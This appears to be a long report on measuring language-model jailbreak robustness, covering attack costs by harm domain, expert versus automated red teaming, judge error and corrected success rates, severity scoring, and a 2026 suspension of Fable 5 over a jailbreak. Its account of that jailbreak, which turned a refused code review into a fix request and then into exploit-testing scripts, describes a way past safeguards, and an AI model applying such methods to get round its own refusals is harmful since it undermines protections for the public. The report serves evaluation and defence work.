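Among models of the same size, the computation needed for an attack mostly agrees with the success rate as a measure of robustness. SFT was the most robust stage of Tulu 3 by both measures. DPO and RLVR had nearly the same success rate under GCG and took nearly the same amount of computation to attack. This suggests that counting computation is more useful for comparing attacks than for comparing models.

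Unlike a single success rate, the full curve can still show whether the more robust model changes with the amount of compute an attacker uses. Under PAIR, the ordinary Qwen3 4B was more robust than SafeRL at low levels of compute but less robust at higher levels. An attacker with little compute would therefore do better against SafeRL, the model with more safety training.

For the tenth model, Qwen3 8B, Ehghaghi and colleagues reused strings that GCG had optimised on a different model. An attacker targeting a closed model would have to do the same, because GCG needs access to the target's parameters. The strings worked on 15% of requests, and the success rate levelled off early, so more computation of this kind would probably not have helped.

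The models ranked similarly on a second benchmark, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. The absolute figures are less reliable. At the text lengths given in the paper, one call to the judge would take about 29 TFLOPs, which is more than the compute listed for several whole attacks.

FLOPs also leave out much of the effort and expense of an attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues mention memory, delays and how easily the work can run in parallel. Someone attacking a closed model pays the company's price per token, regardless of how much computation the model uses. The count also excludes human work. JailBroken seems to take little effort partly because other people had already invented its templates.

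### FAR.AI's dollar estimates

The price of using a closed model is easier to observe than the computation involved. The AI Security Leaderboard reports an average cost of $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure is FAR.AI's spending on its random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who tries the attack variants in random order, running FAR.AI's short first-stage test of eight requests on each and dropping those that fail. The attacker tests each remaining variant on 103 requests in total and stops at the first one confirmed as universal. A variant that works 75% of the time has at most about a 5% chance of passing the 103-request test, while one that works 85% of the time has about an 80%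 chance.

The expected cost is

cost = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*V*/*W*) × *R*,

where *c* is the average price of an attempt and *s* is the average chance that a variant passes the short test. *V* is the number of variants, *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, and *R* is a correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose there are 1,000 variants, an attempt costs two cents, 10% of variants pass the short test and 20 variants would pass both tests. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per variant on average, which costs 35 cents, and tries about 50 variants, for a total of $17.50. If *R* is 1.5, the estimate rises to about $26.

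*R* uses the overlap measure described earlier. It is 1 if the working variants have nothing in common and 10 if there are ten identical variants. Discounting near-duplicates makes sense for an attacker who searches one technique at a time. But for the attacker that Timm and colleagues describe, similarity doesn't change the average number of tries. If ten of 1,000 variants work and the order is random, this attacker needs about 91 tries on average to find the first working one, however alike the ten are. The correction therefore makes the estimates too high for this attacker.

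The estimates by harm domain are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

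When no variant worked, *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an almost infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore set *W* to 3, using the rule of three, which applies to any test with no successes. They conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

That is too strong, because the formula gives an average cost and some attackers will spend less. If three in every 1,000 variants worked, an attacker would have about a 28% chance of finding one for a third of the average cost. The bound also can't rank the models that FAR.AI failed to break, because all 12 empty results have the same value, even though the formula includes the price of an attempt, which differs between companies.

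A developer can search for much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for jailbreaks, measured in hours on an A100 (an AI chip released in 2020). Even at $1 an hour, that search would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's bound. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says intensive automated red teaming found universal jailbreaks, which the company used to improve GPT-5.6's safeguards.

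Timm and colleagues tested how much their choices affected the estimates. Without the short test, the median cost across domains rose from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. Grok was the cheapest model to break at every setting, but breaking Gemini cost 2.3 to 3.6 times as much, depending on the settings of the short test. The headline averages differ by a factor of 4.8.

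They also found that the estimated cost fell when they raised the success rate required of a universal jailbreak. In this method, a stricter requirement reduces the number of requests needed to confirm a jailbreak, although it should also make one harder to find. Much of the estimated cost therefore comes from proving that a jailbreak is reliable, which an attacker who wants the answer to a single question doesn't need to do.

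The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else, the figures show relative difficulty but not an actual price. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target.

### What an expert adds

FAR.AI's random and expert-guided searches produced similar rankings of where the models were weak (the rank correlation of 0.93 mentioned earlier), but very different success rates. At those rates, someone choosing variants at random would need about 16 tries to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the expert's variants, it would take one or two tries for Grok and about two for Gemini. Gemini's better safeguards would therefore slow an unskilled attacker considerably but would hardly affect a skilled one.

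The gap might have been different with another expert. On The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave suggested that people are better than automated search at recognising a pattern that will work widely rather than one that happened to work once.

AISI measures expert effort directly. Its red team has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so the time an expert needs to break a system is more informative than a count of broken systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak, using a publicly known vulnerability. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

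This is a 40-fold difference, but it comes from one campaign per model. If the chance of success were constant from minute to minute, the two times would be consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. Expert searches are probably less random than that. That the second model required a new attack is also evidence that it was harder to break.

The expert hours needed to jailbreak a model also vary between domains. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, a difference almost as large as that between AISI's two models. A company could therefore appear far ahead of a competitor simply because testers attacked its best-defended domain.

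The time an attack takes also depends on the attackers' experience. A team that has attacked many models already has ideas to try, so what takes it seven hours may take someone else weeks. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. If its red team has become more skilled over time, the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours is stronger evidence that safeguards have improved.

### People compared with automated attackers

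*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a website where people practise attacking language models. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. But only 5.2% of users chose to automate their attacks. They may have been more skilled than the others, or may have automated only the challenges they had already worked out how to solve. The difference is therefore weak evidence that automation would help other users.

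*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It describes an automated system that picks attacks from a library. The system succeeded 75% of the time with only attacks invented by people and 78% of the time with only attacks proposed by an AI model. It did better with both kinds than with either alone. Because the same software carried out all the attacks, the results compare human and machine ideas for attacks, but they do not show how well a person carrying out attacks would do compared with the software.

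*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains why human and automated attacks are difficult to compare directly. Open competitions attract many beginners, and some participants send the same attack repeatedly, so the average human success rate understates what skilled people can do. Automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people before their first success, but they may take less time.

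Competitions are also hard to price. In the prompt-injection competition described earlier, the organisers paid $40,000 in prizes and received 8,648 successful attacks, or about $4.60 per successful attack. That leaves out the participants' time. If each of the 464 participants had spent ten hours, their labour at $50 an hour would have been worth $232,000, or about $27 per successful attack.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

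Excluding adaptive attacks matters most for the models that FAR.AI did not break. Timm and colleagues note that fixed attacks tend to stop working against the most robust models, where adaptive attacks can be particularly effective.

GPT-5.5 shows how much this can change a result. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed variants was a universal jailbreak against it in any domain, including cyber. But according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's researchers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI provided. Six hours of an expert's time would cost $1,200 at $200 an hour, far below the $14,200 bound for the models in FAR.AI's cost table with no successful variants.

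OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's result, so the two tests may not have been run against the same ones. AISI and FAR.AI also define a universal jailbreak differently. Still, the comparison fits a broader pattern. Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive testing defeated 12 recent defences that had looked strong under fixed attacks.

Adaptive attacks don't always need an expert to run them. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the best-defended models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

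Developers still publish results on their own sets of jailbreaks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI collected those jailbreaks by attacking GPT-5.6 or earlier models, the test favours Astra, because the jailbreaks were not developed to exploit Astra's own weaknesses. To compare the effort needed to jailbreak each model, evaluators would give the same attackers an equal budget for each and let them adapt their attacks to both.

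## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Changing the judge can greatly change a published success rate or vulnerability count, even if the attacks and responses stay the same.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. The rule takes almost no compute, but it counts gibberish as a success and counts a response that apologises before complying as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a jailbreak that scored 0% against every model under a keyword rule and up to 43% against GPT models under a newer judge.

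Researchers can decide whether an attack succeeded by using a trained classifier, which is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless responses. They can also give a general-purpose language model written instructions on what counts as a successful attack and use it as a judge. People can read the responses themselves, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use human labels to check an automated judge on a sample.

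Two rates describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successful.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested one classifier and three small language models on 596 responses, each labelled by three people. The rates below are calculated from Gao's figures.

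| Judge | TPR | FPR | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The comparison probably favours the classifier, because the responses come from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate it and because Gao didn't tune the instructions for the language models. But a larger sample of attacks would not close a gap between 3% and 53%, since every judge saw the same responses.

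Newer language models also vary in how accurately they judge whether an attack succeeded. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared the verdicts of three such models on 279 conversations with those agreed by two cybersecurity PhD students. The models' F1 scores, which penalise both missed successes and false alarms, were 86%, 66% and 62%.

### Refusing, complying and helping

A model that doesn't refuse has not necessarily helped the attacker, because it may agree and then give vague or false instructions. StrongREJECT, a set of requests with an automated grader, drew attention to this problem in 2024. Gao recounts that it showed many jailbreaks with high success rates were "empty", because the responses had little real content.

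StrongREJECT's grader is no longer the obvious choice. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested it against other judges on StrongREJECT's own human-labelled responses. With a Qwen model doing the grading, the StrongREJECT grader's scores differed from the human ones by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.19 for a plainly instructed judge and 0.15 for a new method. The plain judge's figure is less impressive than it looks because only 21% of the responses were jailbreaks, so a judge that never flagged anything would also have a low average error.

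Researchers also disagree about what should count as a successful attack. *JailMeter* (2026) requires a complete, clear and on-topic answer to the harmful question. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as harmful if the model shows intent to comply, even if the malicious code it writes wouldn't run. The first criterion better reflects what an attacker gains, while the second better reflects whether the model's safety training failed.

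In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), four judges scored the same stored responses, and the attack success rates they reported differed by a factor of two to four. They disagreed about code that had the structure of an attack but lacked the working harmful part. Each judge may have applied its own criterion correctly. We can call a judge's score wrong only after the red team has defined which responses should count as successes, using the success criterion *s* in the threat model described earlier.

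### How errors change the success rate

Suppose a share α of responses are real successes. The judge counts a fraction TPR of these, and it also counts a fraction FPR of the remaining 1 − α. The success rate we should expect it to report is therefore

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally vulnerable, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both:

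| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For system A, the calculation is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. System B looks 14 percentage points more vulnerable only because the judge flags its responses more readily, a difference that the judge's overall accuracy doesn't show.

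False positives matter most when attacks rarely work. If α is zero, the expected ASR equals the FPR. With the 2.3% FPR of FAR.AI's judges, attacks on a model that never gave a harmful response would still appear to succeed about 2.3% of the time. Some of the one-attempt rates quoted earlier for leading models are barely higher than that, although they come from a different test with its own judge.

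False positives also build up over repeated attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied Best-of-N jailbreaking, which keeps resending a request with small random changes. On the 20 hardest requests, its judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses, and almost all the apparent jailbreaks were false. At that rate, 100 independent attempts have a 76% chance of producing at least one false success. As *K* grows, the *K*-attempt success rate could therefore approach 100% even if the model is never jailbroken.

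Schwinn and colleagues ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests, and had people label 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. In one comparison, correcting for false positives moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate of all the attacks to the lowest.

They also tested four other judges on a balanced sample of these responses and concluded that judges do little better than a coin flip. That conclusion is too broad, because the sample contained only responses that one judge had already flagged and so left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The 22% is more worrying, because it means nearly four in five of the successes the first judge reported were false.

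### Correcting the rate

If we know a judge's error rates, we can rearrange the formula to recover the true success rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction fails when TPR and FPR are nearly equal. With a TPR of 0.35 and an FPR of 0.30, we divide by 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the measured ASR becomes an error of 20 points in the result. If the two rates are equal, the judge flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about α.

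The correction also fails when the error rates come from too few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to AI recommendations of products and films. On one catalogue, the false positive rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. In the paper's example, about 200 human labels make the interval narrower than 0.1, but the corrected rate there is zero, so the interval can only extend upwards. For systems A and B, 200 labels each (100 harmful and 100 harmless responses) would leave a margin of about nine points on each corrected rate and 13 on the difference, which is almost as large as the 14-point gap that the judge created.

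Gao and Schwinn and colleagues suggest a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. For systems A and B it gives 0.38 and 0.45, which are both too low and still show a false gap. Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed, so a precision figure from one test can't be reused in a test where success is much rarer.

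### Changing only the judge

Companies often test their models with vulnerability scanners, which send a large collection of known attacks and report a success rate for each type. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined the open-source scanner Garak in *When Scanners Lie*. About 82% of its built-in judges are rules, such as keyword searches, and the rest are models.

Researchers ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, and collected about 23,000 responses. They judged every response twice, first with Garak's default judge for that category and then with the language model Grok-4.1, which received the same general instructions for every category. In 22 of the 25 categories, the two verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses. In six they differed on more than half, and in one, called Misleading, on 97%.

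Disagreement doesn't show which judge is right, so Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the responses in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 89%, though Garak's judges did better than Grok in four categories. A majority vote of three language models agreed with it 88% of the time, slightly less often than Grok alone.

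Erez and colleagues report that success rates could vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. They calculated this range from how often two judges, Grok and GPT-5.2, disagreed, so it is an upper limit, not an observed change. Two judges can disagree on a third of responses and still produce the same success rate, if both count the same number of attacks as successful.

They propose finding the categories where judges disagree, checking those with an independent verifier, and replacing the default judge only where the replacement does better. Replacing the first few judges raised accuracy from 72% to 82% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements. Replacing every judge cost $5.25 and lowered accuracy slightly, to 89.3%.

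This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but the accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2's verdicts being correct. The paper's first author alone checked 200 of them and agreed with 93%. Grok and GPT-5.2, both language models, may also share mistakes that a keyword rule would not make, which would exaggerate Grok's advantage. The results cover only one scanner, so they don't show how unstable others are.

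### How far people agree

Judges are usually checked against human labels, but people don't always agree on whether an attack succeeded. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three people labelled 100 responses with a kappa of 0.97. In *ATTCK-R*, two students reached 0.73.

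Agreement was lower in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), where two people gave the same label to 76% of 288 responses. If both were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right about 86% of the time, and even a perfect judge would agree with each of them on only about 86% of responses. The automated judge in that study agreed with them on 82% and 81%, so many of its apparent errors could be the people's mistakes.

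The mix of easy and difficult responses probably explains part of the range. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an automated grader judged each response five times, and one person labelled 618 of the responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The person agreed with the grader on 79% of the responses where its five verdicts were unanimous, but on only 56% of those where the verdicts were split, which is no better than chance.

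When this person relabelled 124 of the responses later, the new label matched the old one 93% of the time, so the labelling wasn't random. The person also counted 494 successes, compared with 402 in the automated labels, which suggests that they consistently defined success more broadly. Written criteria with examples of borderline responses would probably help more here than a larger panel of labellers.

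Automated judges can agree with each other more than people do. On whether an attack succeeded, *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, reported a kappa of 0.94 between language models and 0.78 among three people. Higher agreement doesn't make the models more accurate, though. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. A panel of judges, like the five in Franco's test, can correct mistakes that only one judge makes, but not mistakes that most of them share.

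### Requests that aren't harmful

Even a perfect judge of compliance can't correct for faulty requests, such as most of the ten "political activities" requests mentioned earlier. OpenAI's policy at the time banned, among other things, campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at how Llama 3 responded to each request.

In one request, Llama 3 was asked whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, with no mention of politics. It replied that it could help and requested details, apparently interpreting this as a marketing campaign. Another request was for talking points for a speech on an unnamed policy, and Llama 3 chose single-payer healthcare as the policy. A person can give such a speech without running a political campaign, so it is unclear whether the response broke the rules.

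Complying would clearly violate the policy for only one of the ten requests, which asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Llama 3 refused it. A model that complied with only the other nine would score 90% without clearly breaking the policy, while a model that complied with only this one would score 10%.

A stricter judge would only partly solve the problem of harmless requests in a test set. If no reasonable answer to a request could break the policy, a correct judge would never count an attack using it as a success, and the request would lower every model's attack success rate without testing anything. Red teams can find many of these requests by sending each request in the set without a jailbreak. If most models comply, someone should check whether the request is harmful before treating the result as a safety failure.

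### When a shared judge cancels its errors

Researchers often reply that judge errors don't matter for comparisons, because every model or method faces the same judge. The formula shows when this is right. If TPR and FPR are the same for both systems, then

ASR_A − ASR_B = (TPR − FPR) × (α_A − α_B).

As long as TPR is larger than FPR, the more vulnerable system will have the higher expected ASR, but the gap between the systems shrinks. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, true rates of 10% and 2% become expected measured rates of 13.5% and 6.7%, so a fivefold difference looks like a twofold one.

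If a judge's error rates differ between two systems, its errors add to the real difference between their measured results. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the error in a comparison equals the difference between the two systems' biases. Each bias is FPR × (1 − α) − (1 − TPR) × α, where FPR and TPR are the judge's false and true positive rates and α is the true share of positive cases. Crayton studied how the wording of a follow-up message affects whether models make claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The judge had an overall F1 of 0.92, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six wordings.

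On 300 matched cases, two of the wordings differed by 9.3 points by the judge's labels but by 2.3 points by the reference labels, and the smaller difference could easily be chance. The reference labels came from another language model, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the judge was wrong. The false positive rates also came from only 48 responses per wording.

Jailbreak studies provide similar evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the ranking, so at least one judge must have treated the models differently. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart for two of the target models, and human agreement with one of the study's main judges was especially low for two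 models.

Other studies support using a shared judge. *DACE* (2026), which compares methods of safety training, found that three judges ranked the methods in the same order. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, all four judges agreed on which of two conditions had the higher success rate, although their totals were very different. But judges can share a bias, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a check against human judgments.

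*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) checked its judge against 250 human labels. Using the human labels instead raised the estimated success rate by 7.2 points in one condition and lowered it by 3.4 in another, so a gap between those two conditions could have moved by nearly 11 points. None of the paper's main rankings reversed, because the important gaps were large enough, but a five-point gap might not have held.

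Applying the same correction for judge error to both models can make their comparison less accurate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large marked biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. A shared correction, which treats these differences as equal, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

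Separate corrections removed most of the bias, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler got the direction right with prediction-powered inference, which starts from each model's human-labelled success rate and uses the judge's verdicts on the remaining responses only to adjust it. But the estimated lead was 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

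## What a severity score measures: the scales proposed for jailbreaks

A successful attack can produce anything from a rude joke to instructions for sabotaging a power grid, so red teams also rate the severity of each finding. Companies use these ratings to decide what to fix first. In June 2026, a disagreement over the severity of a single jailbreak took two of the most capable AI models offline for almost three weeks.

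### Four things called severity

People use the word "severity" for at least four different quantities.

Topic severity is how much harm the subject of a request could do. Anthropic uses it to sort cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories, from most to least severe: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual use; low-risk dual use; and benign requests, such as debugging. "Dual use" requests can serve attackers or defenders.

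Response severity is how much harm the model's answer could do. *FORTRESS* (2025) is a set of 500 expert-written prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. Each prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the response, so a vague answer to an alarming request can get a low score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average risk score was 14.09 out of 100.

Technique severity is how powerful an attack method is, including how many kinds of request and how many models it works on. FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks is one measure of it.

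Real-world risk is the harm we should expect the jailbreak to cause. It depends on who can obtain the technique, whether they would use it, and what they could have done without it.

A finding can be high on one of these and low on another. Suppose a red team reports four findings:

| Finding | Topic | Response | Technique | Real-world risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off prompt gets vague, incorrect steps for making a nerve agent | High | Low | Low | Low |
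| A reusable prompt makes every major chatbot discuss any banned weapon, but only at the level of an encyclopedia | High | Low | High | Low |
| A one-off prompt gets a working exploit for a flaw that nearly everyone patched years ago | High | High | Low | Low |
| A one-off prompt to debug some code reveals an unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of servers | Low | High | Low | High |

The unknown flaw comes last if the team ranks its findings by topic, but first if it ranks them by real-world risk. Scoring the request and the response separately, as Oathout and colleagues advise, would catch the nerve-agent case. It wouldn't distinguish the old exploit from the unknown flaw unless the team also considered what attackers can already do.

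### How CVSS scores software flaws

Most proposals for rating jailbreaks imitate the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a software vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, and each answer has a numerical value. In version 3.1, the basic calculation is

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *K* × *P* × *U*

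score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

*C*, *I* and *A* reflect how much the attacker can read, change and shut down. The other four values reflect how easy the attack is: whether it works over the internet (*V*), whether it needs special conditions (*K*), whether the attacker needs an account (*P*), and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file (*U*). The formula changes slightly if the flaw also lets the attacker damage other systems.

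A flaw that lets an attacker take full control of a device over the internet, without an account or any help from a user, has an impact of 5.87 and an exploitability of 3.89, so it scores 9.8. If the attacker needs physical access to the device, *V* falls from 0.85 to 0.20, exploitability falls to 0.91 and the score falls to 6.8. A flaw with no impact scores zero, however easy the attack is. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

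Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that this basic score describes only the flaw itself, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer is open to the internet. Security teams have developed other systems to supply this information. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a framework for deciding how to respond to a flaw, and a US government directive has made it the basis for federal patching requirements in place of CVSS.

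CVSS has optional questions about threats and local conditions, but most organisations skip them, according to Resilient Cyber. Jailbreak scores will need similar context, because the same technique is much more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot.

### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work and released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

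Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. They asked Fable 5 to review the code for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and used a manual, multi-step process to turn the output into scripts that test the fixes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

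*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

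Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called it a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic reports that in later, more thorough tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration exploit.

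Herrera and Nolan report that administration officials heard the argument about other models and still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it.

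The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks added that the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company says Anthropic received no details and never refused to fix anything.

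Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. The Decoder reports that more than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter to the government. According to Axios, they argued in the letter that other leading models had the same issue. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

There is strong evidence that Fable 5's outputs were unremarkable, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. Testing a model on code with known or planted flaws shows whether it will look for vulnerabilities, but such code may be too easy to show how well a Mythos-class model can find new ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. The officials may have worried that it would on harder code, and a small test that exposed none cannot rule this out.

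Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the government ran its own tests, but gives no results. The length of the suspension isn't a good guide to severity either, because the government and Anthropic were already in conflict over a Pentagon contract and who had access to Mythos.

To get the models back online, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company also says researchers from the government's CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". But an official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had rejected an earlier round of changes as not good enough. Both accounts could be true, since officials can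 find a safeguard strong and still want it stronger. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day, with Mythos 5 still limited to approved organisations.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When it announced the models' return, Anthropic said that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were most urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to act. It had begun drafting a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In early July, Anthropic published an early version, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. A rater works through it in order:

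1. Score the capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. A score of 4, the highest, means that the output is at the level of an expert or greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. If the score is zero, stop and record the finding as CJS-0.
2. Score the breadth, meaning how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
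3. Score the ease of weaponization, meaning how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
4. Score the discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.
5. Add the four scores and convert the sum into a level: none or informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4).
6. Raise the level if the sum seems to understate the danger. The rater may never lower it.

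Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill, in hacking for the first and in using language models for the second. A jailbreak that needs dozens of careful prompts but then produces exploits that only a top specialist could write is high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output counts against capability gain. If most of the supposed vulnerabilities are false alarms and an attacker needs expertise to pick out the real ones, the model has replaced less of the expertise needed for the attack.

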